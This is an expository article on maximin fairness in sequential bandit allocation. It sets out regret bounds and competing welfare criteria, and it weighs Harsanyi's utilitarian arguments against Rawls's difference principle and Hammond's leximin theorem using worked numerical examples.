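# Maximin fairness in sequential allocation: maximising the worst-off user's expected reward

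## Repeated allocation under uncertainty and the ways to score it

Maximin (short for "maximise the minimum") fairness in sequential allocation means assigning options or goods over many rounds so that the user who ends up with the least gets as much as possible. The planner serves several users and learns how good each option is only by assigning it to someone. Most mathematical work on such problems maximises the total reward across all users rather than the reward of the worst-off user. Papers also call the maximin objective egalitarian, max-min or Rawlsian, the last after the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle holds that social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

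Lim, Tan and Soh (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits for Egalitarian Assignment*, describe several users who each run the same job every hour, such as a database update, on shared cloud machines. Each machine's speed varies with what else is running on the hardware, and nobody knows in advance which machines are fast on average. If the planner cares only about the users' combined waiting time, it makes no difference whether the slow machine goes to a different user each hour or to the same user all year. It matters a great deal under the maximin objective, which depends only on the total wait of the user who waits longest.

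### Users, arms and rounds

There are n users, k arms and T rounds. An arm is an option whose average value the planner does not know. The term comes from slot machines, nicknamed "one-armed bandits", and these problems are called multi-armed bandits after the standard example of a gambler choosing among machines that look identical but pay out differently. In each round the planner makes an assignment and receives a random reward. Rewards from a given arm come from a fixed distribution with mean μ, so a long run of rewards is much stronger evidence about μ than a single one. The planner sees the reward from each assignment it made and from no other, which is called semi-bandit feedback.

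Models differ in who receives the reward. In the model of Lim and colleagues, every user gets an arm in each round, no two users share one, and an arm's mean reward is the same for every user. In *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness*, Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues (2025) have the planner choose one arm for everybody, as when a television channel picks an evening programme that viewers of different ages like more or less. The unknown means then form a table with a row for each user and a column for each arm. In *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025) have a new user arrive in each round, take one reward and leave, like successive patients in a clinical trial, so there are as many users as rounds.

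### Learning by assigning

A planner serving a single user may never find the best arm if it settles on the first one that gives a good reward, but it wastes rounds on poor arms if it keeps testing them all. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes this as a tradeoff between exploration, which means trying arms to acquire information, and exploitation, which means choosing the arm that looks best on the information so far.

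The usual yardstick is regret, the shortfall from a benchmark planner who knew the means all along. If μ* is the highest mean and the planner picks arm a₁ in the first round, a₂ in the second and so on, then

R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

If two arms have mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, regret grows by 0.3 each time the worse arm is chosen and otherwise stays the same.

One crude strategy is to try every arm equally often for a while and then commit to the best-looking one. Even if the planner picks the ideal length for the trial period, the regret bound that Slivkins derives grows roughly as T^(2/3), because the hopeless arms get as many trials as the promising ones. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) avoids this waste. Its standard version comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, and for rewards between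 0 and 1 it runs as follows:

1. Try every arm once.
2. For each arm, take its average reward so far and add a margin of √(2 ln t / N), where t is the number of rounds so far and N the number of times the planner has tried that arm.
3. Pick the arm with the highest sum.
4. Record the reward and go back to step 2.

An arm can rank first because its rewards have been high or because the planner has rarely tried it, and either is a good reason to pick it. After 1,000 rounds, the margin added for uncertainty is 1.18 for an arm tried 10 times and 0.17 for an arm tried 500 times.

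The proof relies on the fact that an arm's true mean almost always lies within one margin of its observed average. If this holds and the planner still picks an arm whose mean is Δ below the best, that arm's sum must be at least as high as the best arm's sum, which is at least μ*. The inferior arm's sum is also at most its own mean plus two margins. So Δ is at most two margins, and solving for N shows that the planner picks this arm at most about 8 ln T / Δ² times. Each pick loses Δ in expected reward, so the total loss is at most about 8 ln T / Δ. Auer and colleagues ran simulations of 100,000 rounds on several sets of arms, including a pair with means 0.9 and 0.6. For that pair the bound is roughly 310, compared with the 90,000 that an informed planner would expect to collect. For means of 0.55 and 0.45, which are harder to tell apart, it is roughly 920 out of 55,000.

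This regret is of order log T, so for a fixed set of arms, running ten times as long adds only a constant amount. Because Δ is in the denominator, the bound becomes very large when two arms are nearly equal, even though confusing them loses little reward per round. Balancing these two effects gives a bound of order √(kT), up to a logarithmic factor, that holds whatever the arms' means are.

Ignoring constants, at 10,000 rounds log T is about 9 and √T is 100, or 0.0009 and 0.01 per round. At a million rounds they are about 14 and 1,000, or 0.000014 and 0.001 per round. The average loss approaches zero either way, but under a √T guarantee, cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. No rule can do much better than these rates. Auer and colleagues recount that Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that logarithmic growth is unavoidable. For √(kT), Slivkins uses an example in which all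 the arms are equal except one, which is better by an amount of order √(k/T), too little for any planner to reliably find it before the run ends.

With several users, regret can be defined for objectives other than total reward, as the shortfall from what a planner who knows the machines' mean rewards would achieve. Lim and colleagues do this for the maximin objective. Suppose there are two users and three machines with mean rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The two best machines yield 1.5 a round, so the worse-off user cannot average more than 0.75. The planner achieves this by swapping the users between those two machines every round. Maximin regret over T rounds is then 0.75 × T minus the worse-off user's expected total reward.

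### The scoring rules

Write u₁, …, uₙ for the users' expected rewards over the whole run. The candidates are:

| Rule | What the planner maximises |
|---|---|
| Total reward | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ |
| Maximin | the smallest of u₁, …, uₙ |
| Leximin | the smallest; among ties, the second smallest; and so on |
| Nash welfare | (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n), or simply the product |
| Power mean | [(u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p) / n]^(1/p) |

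Leximin breaks ties in maximin by comparing the next-lowest rewards. For example, (2, 3, 9) and (2, 4, 4) have the same minimum, but leximin ranks (2, 4, 4) higher because its second-lowest reward is 4 rather than 3, even though its total is lower (10 against 14).

The power mean is a family of scoring rules with a parameter, p, and most of the other rules are special cases of it. As Sarkar and colleagues set out, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, which for a fixed group of users ranks allocations exactly as the total does. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare. As p goes to minus infinity, the power mean approaches the minimum. For two users with rewards of 9 and 1, the score is 5 at p = 1, 3 at p = 0 and 1.8 at p = −1, and it falls towards 1 as p decreases further. At any finite p below 1, the power mean satisfies the Pigou–Dalton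 transfer principle from economics, which means that moving a little reward from a better-off user to a worse-off one raises the score, even though the total stays the same.

Every u in the table is an expected reward, so the maximin rule here uses the smallest expected reward. A planner could instead take the smallest realised reward in each possible outcome and then average these minimums, which is a different quantity.

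### One helper and two users

Suppose a planner has one helper per round to send to either of two users. A round of help is worth 10 to user A and 2 to user B. The planner knows both values, so there is nothing to learn and the best allocation depends only on the objective. If A gets a share x of the rounds, then A averages 10x per round and B averages 2(1 − x).

The total is 2 + 8x, which is highest when A gets the helper every time. The minimum is highest when the two averages are equal, at 10x = 2(1 − x), so A gets one round in six. The Nash product is 20x(1 − x), which is highest at an even split. The power mean with exponent p is highest when the ratio of A's rounds to B's is 5^(p/(1−p)), which gives the two intermediate rows below.

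| Objective | A's share of rounds | A, per round | B, per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward (p = 1) | all | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Power mean, p = ½ | 5/6 | 8.33 | 0.33 | 8.67 |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | 1/2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 0.31 | 3.09 | 1.38 | 4.47 |
| Maximin | 1/6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |

Under maximin, five rounds in six go to B, who gains less from each round and so needs more of them to reach any given level. Under Nash welfare, the values 10 and 2 only multiply the product by 20, which does not change where it peaks, so the split would be even whatever help was worth to each user. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) adopts Nash welfare partly because it does not depend on the units of measurement, and partly because it penalises inequality more gently than maximin does. If B's reward alone is measured in units a tenth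 of the size, so that 2 becomes 20, A's maximin share rises from one-sixth to two-thirds, and a planner maximising the total sends every round to B instead of A. Unlike Nash welfare, both of those objectives need a common scale for A's reward and B's.

The large gap between A and B also makes the loss in total reward under maximin look large, but with other numbers the loss can be small. In an example from Manupriya and colleagues, here with ten users, one arm gives 1 to the first user and nothing to the others, while a second arm gives nothing to the first user and 0.1 to each of the other nine. A planner maximising the total always picks the first arm, because its total is 1 against 0.9, and nine users get nothing. Picking the first arm in one round out of eleven and the second arm in the rest gives every user an average of about 0.09 per round, and the total falls by only 9 per cent.

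### Fairness to users and fairness to arms

Much of the bandit literature uses "fair" to mean something other than the maximin objective. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, describe a prominent strand of work that guarantees each arm a minimum share of selections. Another strand is meritocratic, and forbids the planner to favour one arm over another unless the favoured arm has a higher expected reward. Their own requirement is that people with similar characteristics have similar chances of each treatment. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, propose that each user control an equal share of the choice and put it on their favourite arm, which would again mean an even split for A and B.

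Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2020) use a typical quota model in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. Each arm has a quota, a fraction below 1/k, and after any number of rounds the planner must have picked the arm at least that fraction of the time, rounded down. The planner maximises total reward subject to these quotas. The required picks also provide some of the exploration, since a fixed fraction of T eventually exceeds the 8 ln T / Δ² trials that UCB needs. In a long enough run, regret against the best quota-respecting policy therefore stays below a constant. Regret against the ordinary benchmark grows in proportion to T, because the planner must keep picking arms it knows are worse.

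Fairness to arms can conflict with fairness to users. With eight cloud machines and seven users, a maximin planner who has identified the slowest machine stops using it. This leaves no user worse off, and a quota for the machine would make everyone wait longer.

The distinction is less clear when the arms stand for people, as in Patil and colleagues' examples of advertisers competing for space on a search page and crowd-workers waiting for tasks. A and B could count as arms too, since each round goes to one or the other. But a quota guarantees a share of the rounds, while the maximin objective concerns expected reward. If A and B each have a quota of 40 per cent, a planner who maximises the total reward within the quotas gives B exactly 40 per cent of the rounds. B then averages 0.8 per round and A averages 6. Quotas for two arms must stay below one half in this model, so no permissible quota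 guarantees B as much as 1 per round, whereas the maximin allocation gives B 1.67.

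## The case for maximising total expected reward

A planner who maximises the total sends every round of help to A and leaves B with nothing. The economist John Harsanyi gave the most developed defence of adding up in this way. As a utilitarian, he judged social arrangements by the total or average well-being they produce. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) note in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had argued for other parts of the doctrine but took the summing for granted. Harsanyi derived it from assumptions about rational choice under risk. His arguments concern utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to a person, rather than the reward that a bandit algorithm records.

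### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi made the first argument in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and restated it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). If a rich man prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official, his preference is personal rather than moral. It would be moral if he chose as though he had the same chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the n members of society.

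Under expected utility theory, a rational chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the largest sum. If U₁, …, Uₙ are the utilities of the n places, that sum is

(1/n)·U₁ + (1/n)·U₂ + … + (1/n)·Uₙ,

which is the average utility. For a fixed group, maximising it also maximises the total.

Suppose for now that the rewards of A and B are utilities. The chooser then prefers always helping A, which gives an even chance of 10 or 0 per round, for an expected utility of 5. Splitting the rounds evenly gives an even chance of 5 or 1, for an expected utility of 3, and the maximin allocation gives 1.67 whoever the chooser turns out to be.

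The chooser takes on each person's tastes along with their circumstances. Harsanyi says that to judge a dormitory menu heavy on fish, one has to ask how much the students like fish. This requires comparing one person's utility with another's. He concedes that such comparisons are often wrong, but people cannot avoid making them, for instance when they decide which friend most needs their time.

Rawls also derived his principles from a choice made in ignorance of one's own place in society, but he rejected the use of probabilities there because no evidence supports them. Harsanyi replied that a chooser cannot avoid probabilities. Suppose someone can have either $100 if a candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses. Either choice implies a belief that the chosen outcome is at least as likely as the other. In the same way, a chooser who follows maximin acts as if the worst place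 were nearly certain.

The betting example shows that a consistent chooser acts on some set of probabilities, but not that they must be equal. To support equal probabilities, Harsanyi interprets 1/n morally, as giving everybody's interests the same weight at the outset. This interpretation suits a planner better, since a planner who knows exactly who A and B are has no real uncertainty about its own place but can still use equal chances as a way of being impartial.

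### The aggregation theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) reached a sum without asking anyone to imagine being someone else. His theorem is about prospects, meaning options whose outcomes are uncertain, and it has three premises:

1. Each user's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The planner's ranking satisfies them too.
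3. If two prospects are equally good for every user, the planner ranks them equally. This is the Pareto condition. A stronger version adds that a prospect is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

The axioms require the ranking to cover every pair of prospects, contain no cycles and have no sudden jumps. They also include independence, which means that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. These premises imply that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the users' utilities plus a constant, or u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b in Mongin's (1994) notation.

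Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs only elementary probability. Put each user's utility on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and let W(a, b) be the planner's utility when A is at a and B is at b. Set W(0, 0) = 0 and W(1, 1) = 1. The proof then compares two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | A gets a, B gets b | both get 0 |
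| Second toss | A gets a, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets b |

1. In both tosses A has an even chance of a or 0, and B has an even chance of b or 0. Each user is indifferent between the tosses, so by the Pareto condition the planner is too.
2. The planner's expected utility is ½W(a, b) for the first toss and ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b) for the second. These are equal, so W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).
3. A's utility scale is built so that having a for certain is as good for A as a chance a of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. With B at 0 throughout, only A is affected, so W(a, 0) = a·W(1, 0). By the same reasoning, W(0, b) = b·W(0, 1).
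4. Therefore W(a, b) = a·W(1, 0) + b·W(0, 1), which is a weighted sum.

The first step makes inequality irrelevant. If a and b are equal, the first toss always leaves the users with equal rewards and the second never does, yet the planner must be indifferent between them. A maximin planner must therefore give up one of the premises. If it compares users' expected rewards, it violates independence, an axiom that the economist Peter Diamond rejected in 1967 because it implies that holding a fair lottery adds no value. If it averages the smallest realised rewards, it violates the Pareto condition.

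### What fixes the weights

A's weight in the proof is W(1, 0), the planner's utility when A has the best outcome and B the worst. The premises do not determine this number, although the stronger Pareto condition guarantees that every weight is positive. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008), in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, add that the weights are unique, up to a common multiple, only if for each person there are two prospects between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Two television viewers with identical tastes do not meet this condition, so we can infer only the sum of their weights from the planner's choices of programme.

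The weights also depend on the scale used for each person. Halving all of B's utility numbers doesn't change B's preferences, but B's weight must then double to preserve the planner's ranking. The economist Amartya Sen objected that a utilitarian would hold the weights fixed whatever the utility functions are.

Equal weights require the further premise of impartiality, which is that an outcome stays equally good if two people swap levels of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that impartiality puts everyone on the same utility scale, but it only makes sense if one person's level can be compared with another's. Without impartiality, the theorem does not settle who should get the helper. For example, if B's weight is more than five times A's, the weighted sum is highest when every round goes to B.

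### Adding up over users and rounds

Maximising a sum also simplifies decisions, because a planner choosing between two assignments that affect only A and B can ignore everybody else. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this condition separability and trace a theorem about it to the economist Marcus Fleming in 1952. With at least three people and some technical conditions, separability leads to a sum of utilities without relying on probability. Harsanyi used it as a third argument.

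Maximin does not satisfy separability, because its ranking of two allocations can depend on the rewards of users who are unaffected by the choice. Suppose users A and B could have expected rewards of 3 and 5, or 4 each. If a third user has 10, a maximin planner prefers 4 each, but if the third user has 1, the planner is indifferent.

The same simplification applies to rounds, because the expected total over a run is the sum of the expected rewards in each round. A planner who knows the mean rewards can therefore send help wherever it adds most in the current round, without tracking who received what before, provided that using the helper now does not reduce what is available later. A planner who is still learning the mean rewards must also consider what each assignment will reveal about them, but the losses still add up across rounds, and the regret bound for UCB relies on this.

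Over a long run, maximising the total may also leave users with similar rewards. Suppose a coin toss in each round decides which of two users would gain 10 from the helper and which would gain 2. Maximising the total sends the helper to the user who would gain 10, which gives each user an average of 5 per round, compared with 3 if the helper alternates between them. No allocation gives the worse-off user a higher expected reward than 5 per round. Luck also matters less as the run gets longer, with a user's total typically within about 10 per cent of 500 after 100 rounds and within about 1 per cent of 50,000 after 10,000 rounds.

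Rewards even out over rounds when each user is often the one who gains most. In the original example, A always gains more, so B never receives anything and the gap between them widens by 10 every round. Rewards also fail to even out when people appear only once, like successive patients in a clinical trial, because a patient who does badly has no later round in which to catch up.

### The separateness of persons

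A person can reasonably accept a bad year in return for several good ones because they live through all of them, but B never enjoys A's rewards. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objects that utilitarianism extends to a whole society the way one person balances gains against losses, and so ignores the fact that people are separate. Robert Nozick made a similar complaint about using one person for another's benefit. *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005) sets his complaint beside a reply from the utilitarian R. M. Hare.

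Hare argues that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests, and that utilitarianism requires this. He holds that we can treat other people's interests as a prudent person treats their own present and future interests without denying that people are separate. Harsanyi answers Rawls's related charge that utilitarians treat the losers merely as means. He argues that denying B a resource because A needs it more, when B had no prior right to it, does not use B's body, abilities or property. If this did treat B merely as a means, then denying A something important to give B a minor benefit would be a worse case of the same thing.

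These replies are convincing against the charge of favouritism, because the total-reward planner would switch to B if B gained more from help. They are less convincing about compensation, because the planner can give B's interests equal weight and still give B nothing in any round, and nothing that A receives makes up for that from B's point of view. Harsanyi's chooser accepts the risk of being B in return for the chance of being A, but the actual B never had that chance.

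Utilitarians can also reply that they would rarely favour such a lopsided allocation, because an extra unit of most goods matters less to someone who already has a lot (diminishing marginal utility). If utility is the square root of a user's average reward, total utility is highest when B gets one round in six. If it is the logarithm, the best split is even. Adding utilities therefore gives the same allocations as the power mean at p = ½ and Nash welfare, respectively. If the utility curve bends more sharply than the logarithm, B gets more than half the rounds, and the allocation approaches maximin as the bend sharpens.

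How much this protects B depends on the curve. With square roots, B averages 0.33 per round, one twenty-fifth of what A gets. B gains less from each round of help, which counts against B in the sum even when B is much worse off.

### When reward is not utility

A bandit algorithm may add up clicks, money or minutes saved, but Harsanyi's theorems require utilities as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined them, which are inferred from the risks a person is willing to take. Harsanyi gives the example of someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The buyer must value $1,000 at least 1,000 times as much as $5, although it is only 200 times as much money.

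Adding up raw rewards assumes that each user cares only about expected reward, and that a unit of reward matters equally to everyone. Suppose a user gets one assignment, and the planner can choose either a certain reward of 4 or a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 0. A planner who maximises expected reward would choose the gamble, because its expected reward is 5. But if the user's utility is the square root of reward, the user would prefer the certain 4, which has a utility of 2, to the gamble, which has an expected utility of about 1.6.

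Converting rewards into utilities can also remove the practical advantage of sums, which is that the planner can decide each round separately. If a user's utility is the square root of everything received so far, help in the first round adds 3.16 to A's utility or 1.41 to B's, so A gets it. In the second round, helping A again would add only 1.31, so B gets the help. The planner has to keep a record of past rewards, much as a maximin planner does. Rounds remain separate only if each round's utility depends only on that round's reward, as it might for a daily meal.

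Even utilities in this sense may not measure how well off people are. Sen argued that the theorems do not support utilitarianism unless utility increases linearly with well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, total utility is higher when two people have 5 units of well-being each than when one has 10 and the other has 0, although total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen and call the resulting view prioritarianism, which gives more weight to a gain the worse off its recipient is.

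Harsanyi maintains that willingness to take risks is good evidence of how much something matters to a person. For instance, someone who accepts serious personal and financial risks to attend university shows how badly they want an education. This supports using utilities to measure the strength of people's wants, but it does not establish that utility is linear in well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that linearity requires a guaranteed amount of well-being to be no better for a person than an even chance of double that amount or nothing. If people are instead right to be cautious with their own well-being, the same theorem implies that the planner should be averse to inequality between them.

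## The case for maximising the worst-off user's expected reward

Rawls judged a society by the prospects of its least advantaged members, mostly for reasons other than caution about risk. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999, revised edition) treats society as a cooperative venture from which everyone should gain. His difference principle therefore allows unequal prospects only if the inequality improves the prospects of those who have least.

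### The difference principle

Suppose a society has equal numbers of entrepreneurs and unskilled workers and can choose between four economic systems, with these expected lifetime incomes:

| System | Each entrepreneur | Each worker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Weak incentives | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Strong incentives | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| Unlimited incentives | 50 | 14 | 64 |

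Higher pay encourages entrepreneurs to train and innovate, which up to a point raises workers' incomes too. The difference principle favours strong incentives because workers earn the most under them. Equal incomes would make everybody poorer. A planner maximising total income would choose unlimited incentives, which give each entrepreneur another 20 and cost each worker 2.

The principle differs slightly from a maximin score. Weak and unlimited incentives have the same minimum, 14, and leximin ranks unlimited incentives higher because the entrepreneurs have more. Rawls leans towards weak incentives. Under weak incentives, the entrepreneurs' advantage still helps the workers, although a larger one would help them more. Under unlimited incentives, the workers would gain if the entrepreneurs had less, which he regards as the greater fault, other things being equal.

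### A choice made in ignorance

Rawls asks which principles people would agree to in the "original position". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the parties as free and equal people behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, religion or plans. They choose from a list of the main theories of justice. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind anyone. The usual reply is that the agreement creates no new obligations and is only a way to work out what people's existing convictions about fairness imply.

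Harsanyi's chooser has a 1/n chance of being each person, whereas Rawls's parties have no probabilities. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four standard rules for choosing without probabilities. Laplace's rule is to treat every possibility as equally likely, as Harsanyi does. Abraham Wald's maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best.

Rawls agrees that Wald's rule is usually a bad guide. In one of his examples, the first option pays either 0 or n, and the second pays either 1/n or 1. The rule picks the second option however large n is, so at n = 1,000 it gives up a chance of 1,000 to avoid the risk of losing a thousandth. He considers the rule reasonable in situations with three features, which work best in combination:

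1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

These conditions help answer an example that Harsanyi uses to ridicule the maximin rule. Someone in New York can keep a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The rule forbids the trip, however safe flying is, because the plane might crash. The risk of death meets the third condition, but the other two fail because accident rates are known and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job.

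Rawls argues that all three conditions hold to a high degree in the original position. The parties cannot even list the societies they might live in, his principles would guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, and a principle of maximising utility might permit serfdom. The danger of serfdom is a good reason to insist on equal liberties, but a weaker reason to adopt the difference principle. A society could guarantee those liberties and a decent minimum income, and then maximise average utility. Nobody would face an intolerable outcome, so the third condition would no longer hold. Rawls later accepted that reasoning from the worst case gives little support for choosing the difference principle over this alternative.

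Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, says that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". The standard compares people, and the rule, which comes from Wald, compares the possible outcomes of one decision. If each user can have either a certain 4 or an even chance of 10 and 0, Wald's rule selects the certain 4, but a planner maximising the smallest expected reward selects the gamble because its expected reward is 5. The planner ignores risk, so Harsanyi's complaint that maximin treats the worst outcome as nearly certain does not apply.

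Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree more about morality than about decision theory. Harsanyi uses equal probabilities to express an ideal of impersonality, in which it does not matter whose utility is whose. Rawls excludes probabilities to model autonomy and reciprocity between separate people. On this reading, neither has made a technical mistake that the other could correct.

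### Reasons other than caution

Someone who permanently agrees to principles has to live with the result and, unlike a gambler, cannot try to win back a loss. Rawls calls this burden the strains of commitment. A person who agreed to maximise the total and then turned out to be user B would have to accept no help in any round so that user A could have 10. Rawls doubts that anyone could make such a promise in good faith.

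Rawls's argument from stability concerns what happens once everyone knows the rules. People tend to support arrangements that promote their own good, and under the difference principle even those with least can see that they benefit from others' advantages. If society maximises the total, the people who lose out will support the arrangement only if they identify strongly with those who gain, and he thinks sympathy is rarely that strong. They may also lose self-respect when they learn that society lowered their prospects to raise those of people who already had more.

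A utilitarian can count resentment and lost self-respect as harms, and might find that society is happiest if it publicly adopts Rawls's principles. Rawls would welcome this result but denies that it would vindicate utilitarianism, because the society would no longer use utility as its public standard of justice.

The better-off make sacrifices under maximin too, and in the helper example A gives up far more than B gains. Rawls answers with an argument from reciprocity. He argues that nobody deserves to have been born talented or rich, so people should treat the distribution of talents as partly a common asset, and those it favours should gain only in ways that also help those who lost out. If the parties start from equal shares, those who would gain least have something like a veto over any inequality, and A has no similar claim to an advantage that came from luck.

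The weight of these arguments depends on the setting. The strains of commitment and the loss of self-respect matter when an arrangement shapes people's whole lives, and they know about it and cannot easily leave. Someone whose database updates run on a slow machine may never learn how the planner assigns machines, and can change provider if they do. The reciprocity argument does not depend on anyone feeling aggrieved, but it assumes that people cooperate to produce something, and cloud customers mostly receive what the planner hands out.

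### How far a bandit objective is Rawlsian

Like the difference principle, the maximin objective judges a whole arrangement by the expectations of the worst-off person, but it lacks most of the theory that surrounds that principle.

Rawls applies his principle to the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, property law and economic system. He contrasts this with "allocative justice", where someone divides a given stock of goods among particular people whose wants are known and who did not produce the goods. In that case, he writes, it is natural to distribute by need, or even to maximise total satisfaction. Dividing a helper's time between A and B is much closer to allocative justice than to designing an economy. Rawls is therefore a poor authority for using maximin there, since he comes close to accepting the utilitarian view of such cases.

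He also measures how well off people are by primary goods, which are things anyone can be expected to want whatever their plans. They include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and a sense of one's own worth. He deliberately ignores how much satisfaction people get from them. This measure could change the allocation in the helper example. If the rewards are earnings, they are themselves primary goods, and equalising them gives A one round in six. If the rewards measure enjoyment, the nearest thing to a primary good is the helper's time. Sharing that time equally gives A half the rounds, which is the Nash welfare allocation rather than the maximin one.

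Rawls defines the least advantaged as a broad group, such as everyone with about the income of an unskilled worker or everyone below half the median income. He accepts that a policy can be just even if it harms people in a narrower category. Free trade, for example, may hurt workers in a protected industry and still be just if it benefits the least advantaged as a class. A bandit planner who treats each individual as a user will often protect someone Rawls would not count as badly off. Treating large income groups as the users would be closer to his theory.

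Finally, the difference principle applies only after society has secured equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Suppose an agency could raise the lowest expected earnings by reserving its best training places for one ethnic group. A planner with only the maximin objective would do so. Rawls would forbid it even if it raised everyone's earnings, because those excluded would lose a fair chance at those places.

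"Rawlsian" is thus a reasonable name for the form of the objective, but misleading if it implies that Rawls's arguments support it. His arguments come closest to supporting it when a public body sets long-term rules for distributing income or opportunities, the users are broad social groups, and basic rights are already secure. For cloud machines or television programmes, maximin needs a different justification.

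### Waste and the leximin repair

Economists have developed a separate argument from simple conditions on how to rank allocations, without an original position or a theory of institutions. It supports leximin rather than plain maximin, because plain maximin can allow waste.

Add a third user, C, to the helper example. Help is worth nothing to C, whose reward is therefore always 0. Every allocation then has a minimum of 0, so a maximin planner has no reason to prefer one to another:

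| Where the helper goes | A, per round | B, per round | C, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always to C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always to A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One round in six to A, the rest to B | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 |

Plain maximin lets the planner always send the helper to C, where it does no good. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest rewards, so it selects the last row, the allocation maximin would choose if C did not exist.

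Rawls, citing Sen, gives a version of leximin but expects societies will rarely need it. He argues that if the better-off stand to gain a lot, there will surely be some way to pass part of the gain to the worst-off. That is plausible for an economy with taxes, but a planner who can assign only the helper cannot pass anything to C.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1976 that three conditions together single out leximin. As Bosmans and Ooghe report the theorem, leximin is the only criterion that satisfies all of them:

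1. **Anonymity.** Swapping two users' rewards makes an allocation neither better nor worse.
2. **Strong Pareto.** An allocation is better if it gives somebody more and nobody less.
3. **Hammond equity.** Suppose a change affects only two users. The worse-off one gains, the better-off one loses, and the first does not overtake the second. Then the change is an improvement, however little the first gains and however much the second loses.

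The third condition, Hammond equity, is far more demanding than the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which the worse-off user receives everything the better-off user gives up. Under Hammond equity, a change can be an improvement even if nearly all of that amount is lost, as when A falls from 1,000 to 100 and B rises from 1 to 1.01.

An example shows how the proof works. Suppose A, B and C could have either (10, 80, 90) or (20, 30, 30). Leximin prefers the second allocation, although its total is 80 against 180. Anyone who accepts the conditions must agree, because the following steps lead from one to the other without ever making things worse:

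| Step | A | B | C | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 80 | 90 | |
| A gains, B loses | 12 | 25 | 90 | Hammond equity |
| A gains, C loses | 14 | 25 | 25 | Hammond equity |
| Everyone gains | 20 | 30 | 30 | Strong Pareto |

This method can compare any two allocations. Under anonymity, the planner can list each allocation's rewards from lowest to highest and skip the initial positions where the lists agree. At the first difference, the user with less takes the role of A. The planner raises that user's reward in small steps, lowering the rewards of better-off users one at a time, until strong Pareto can be used to complete the comparison. If the lists never differ, the allocations are equally good by anonymity.

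Each of the three conditions is needed. Total reward satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto but not Hammond equity. Without anonymity, a planner could follow leximin and break the remaining ties in favour of a named user. Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017) show in *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* that without strong Pareto, anonymity and equity are also compatible with the "antileximax", which favours whichever allocation gives the best-off person less. In the last helper example, that rule would send the helper to C in every round, so nobody would have anything.

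Hammond equity concerns only two people at a time, but the steps in the table can continue through any number of users, so a small gain for one person can outweigh large losses for thousands. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) proves a more general result of this kind. If welfare levels are comparable, people's welfare functions can take any form, and irrelevant alternatives do not affect the choice, then a society that settles every two-person conflict equitably must settle all its choices equitably in the same sense. Someone who finds these losses unacceptable therefore has a reason to reject the two-person condition, even if it seems acceptable on its own.

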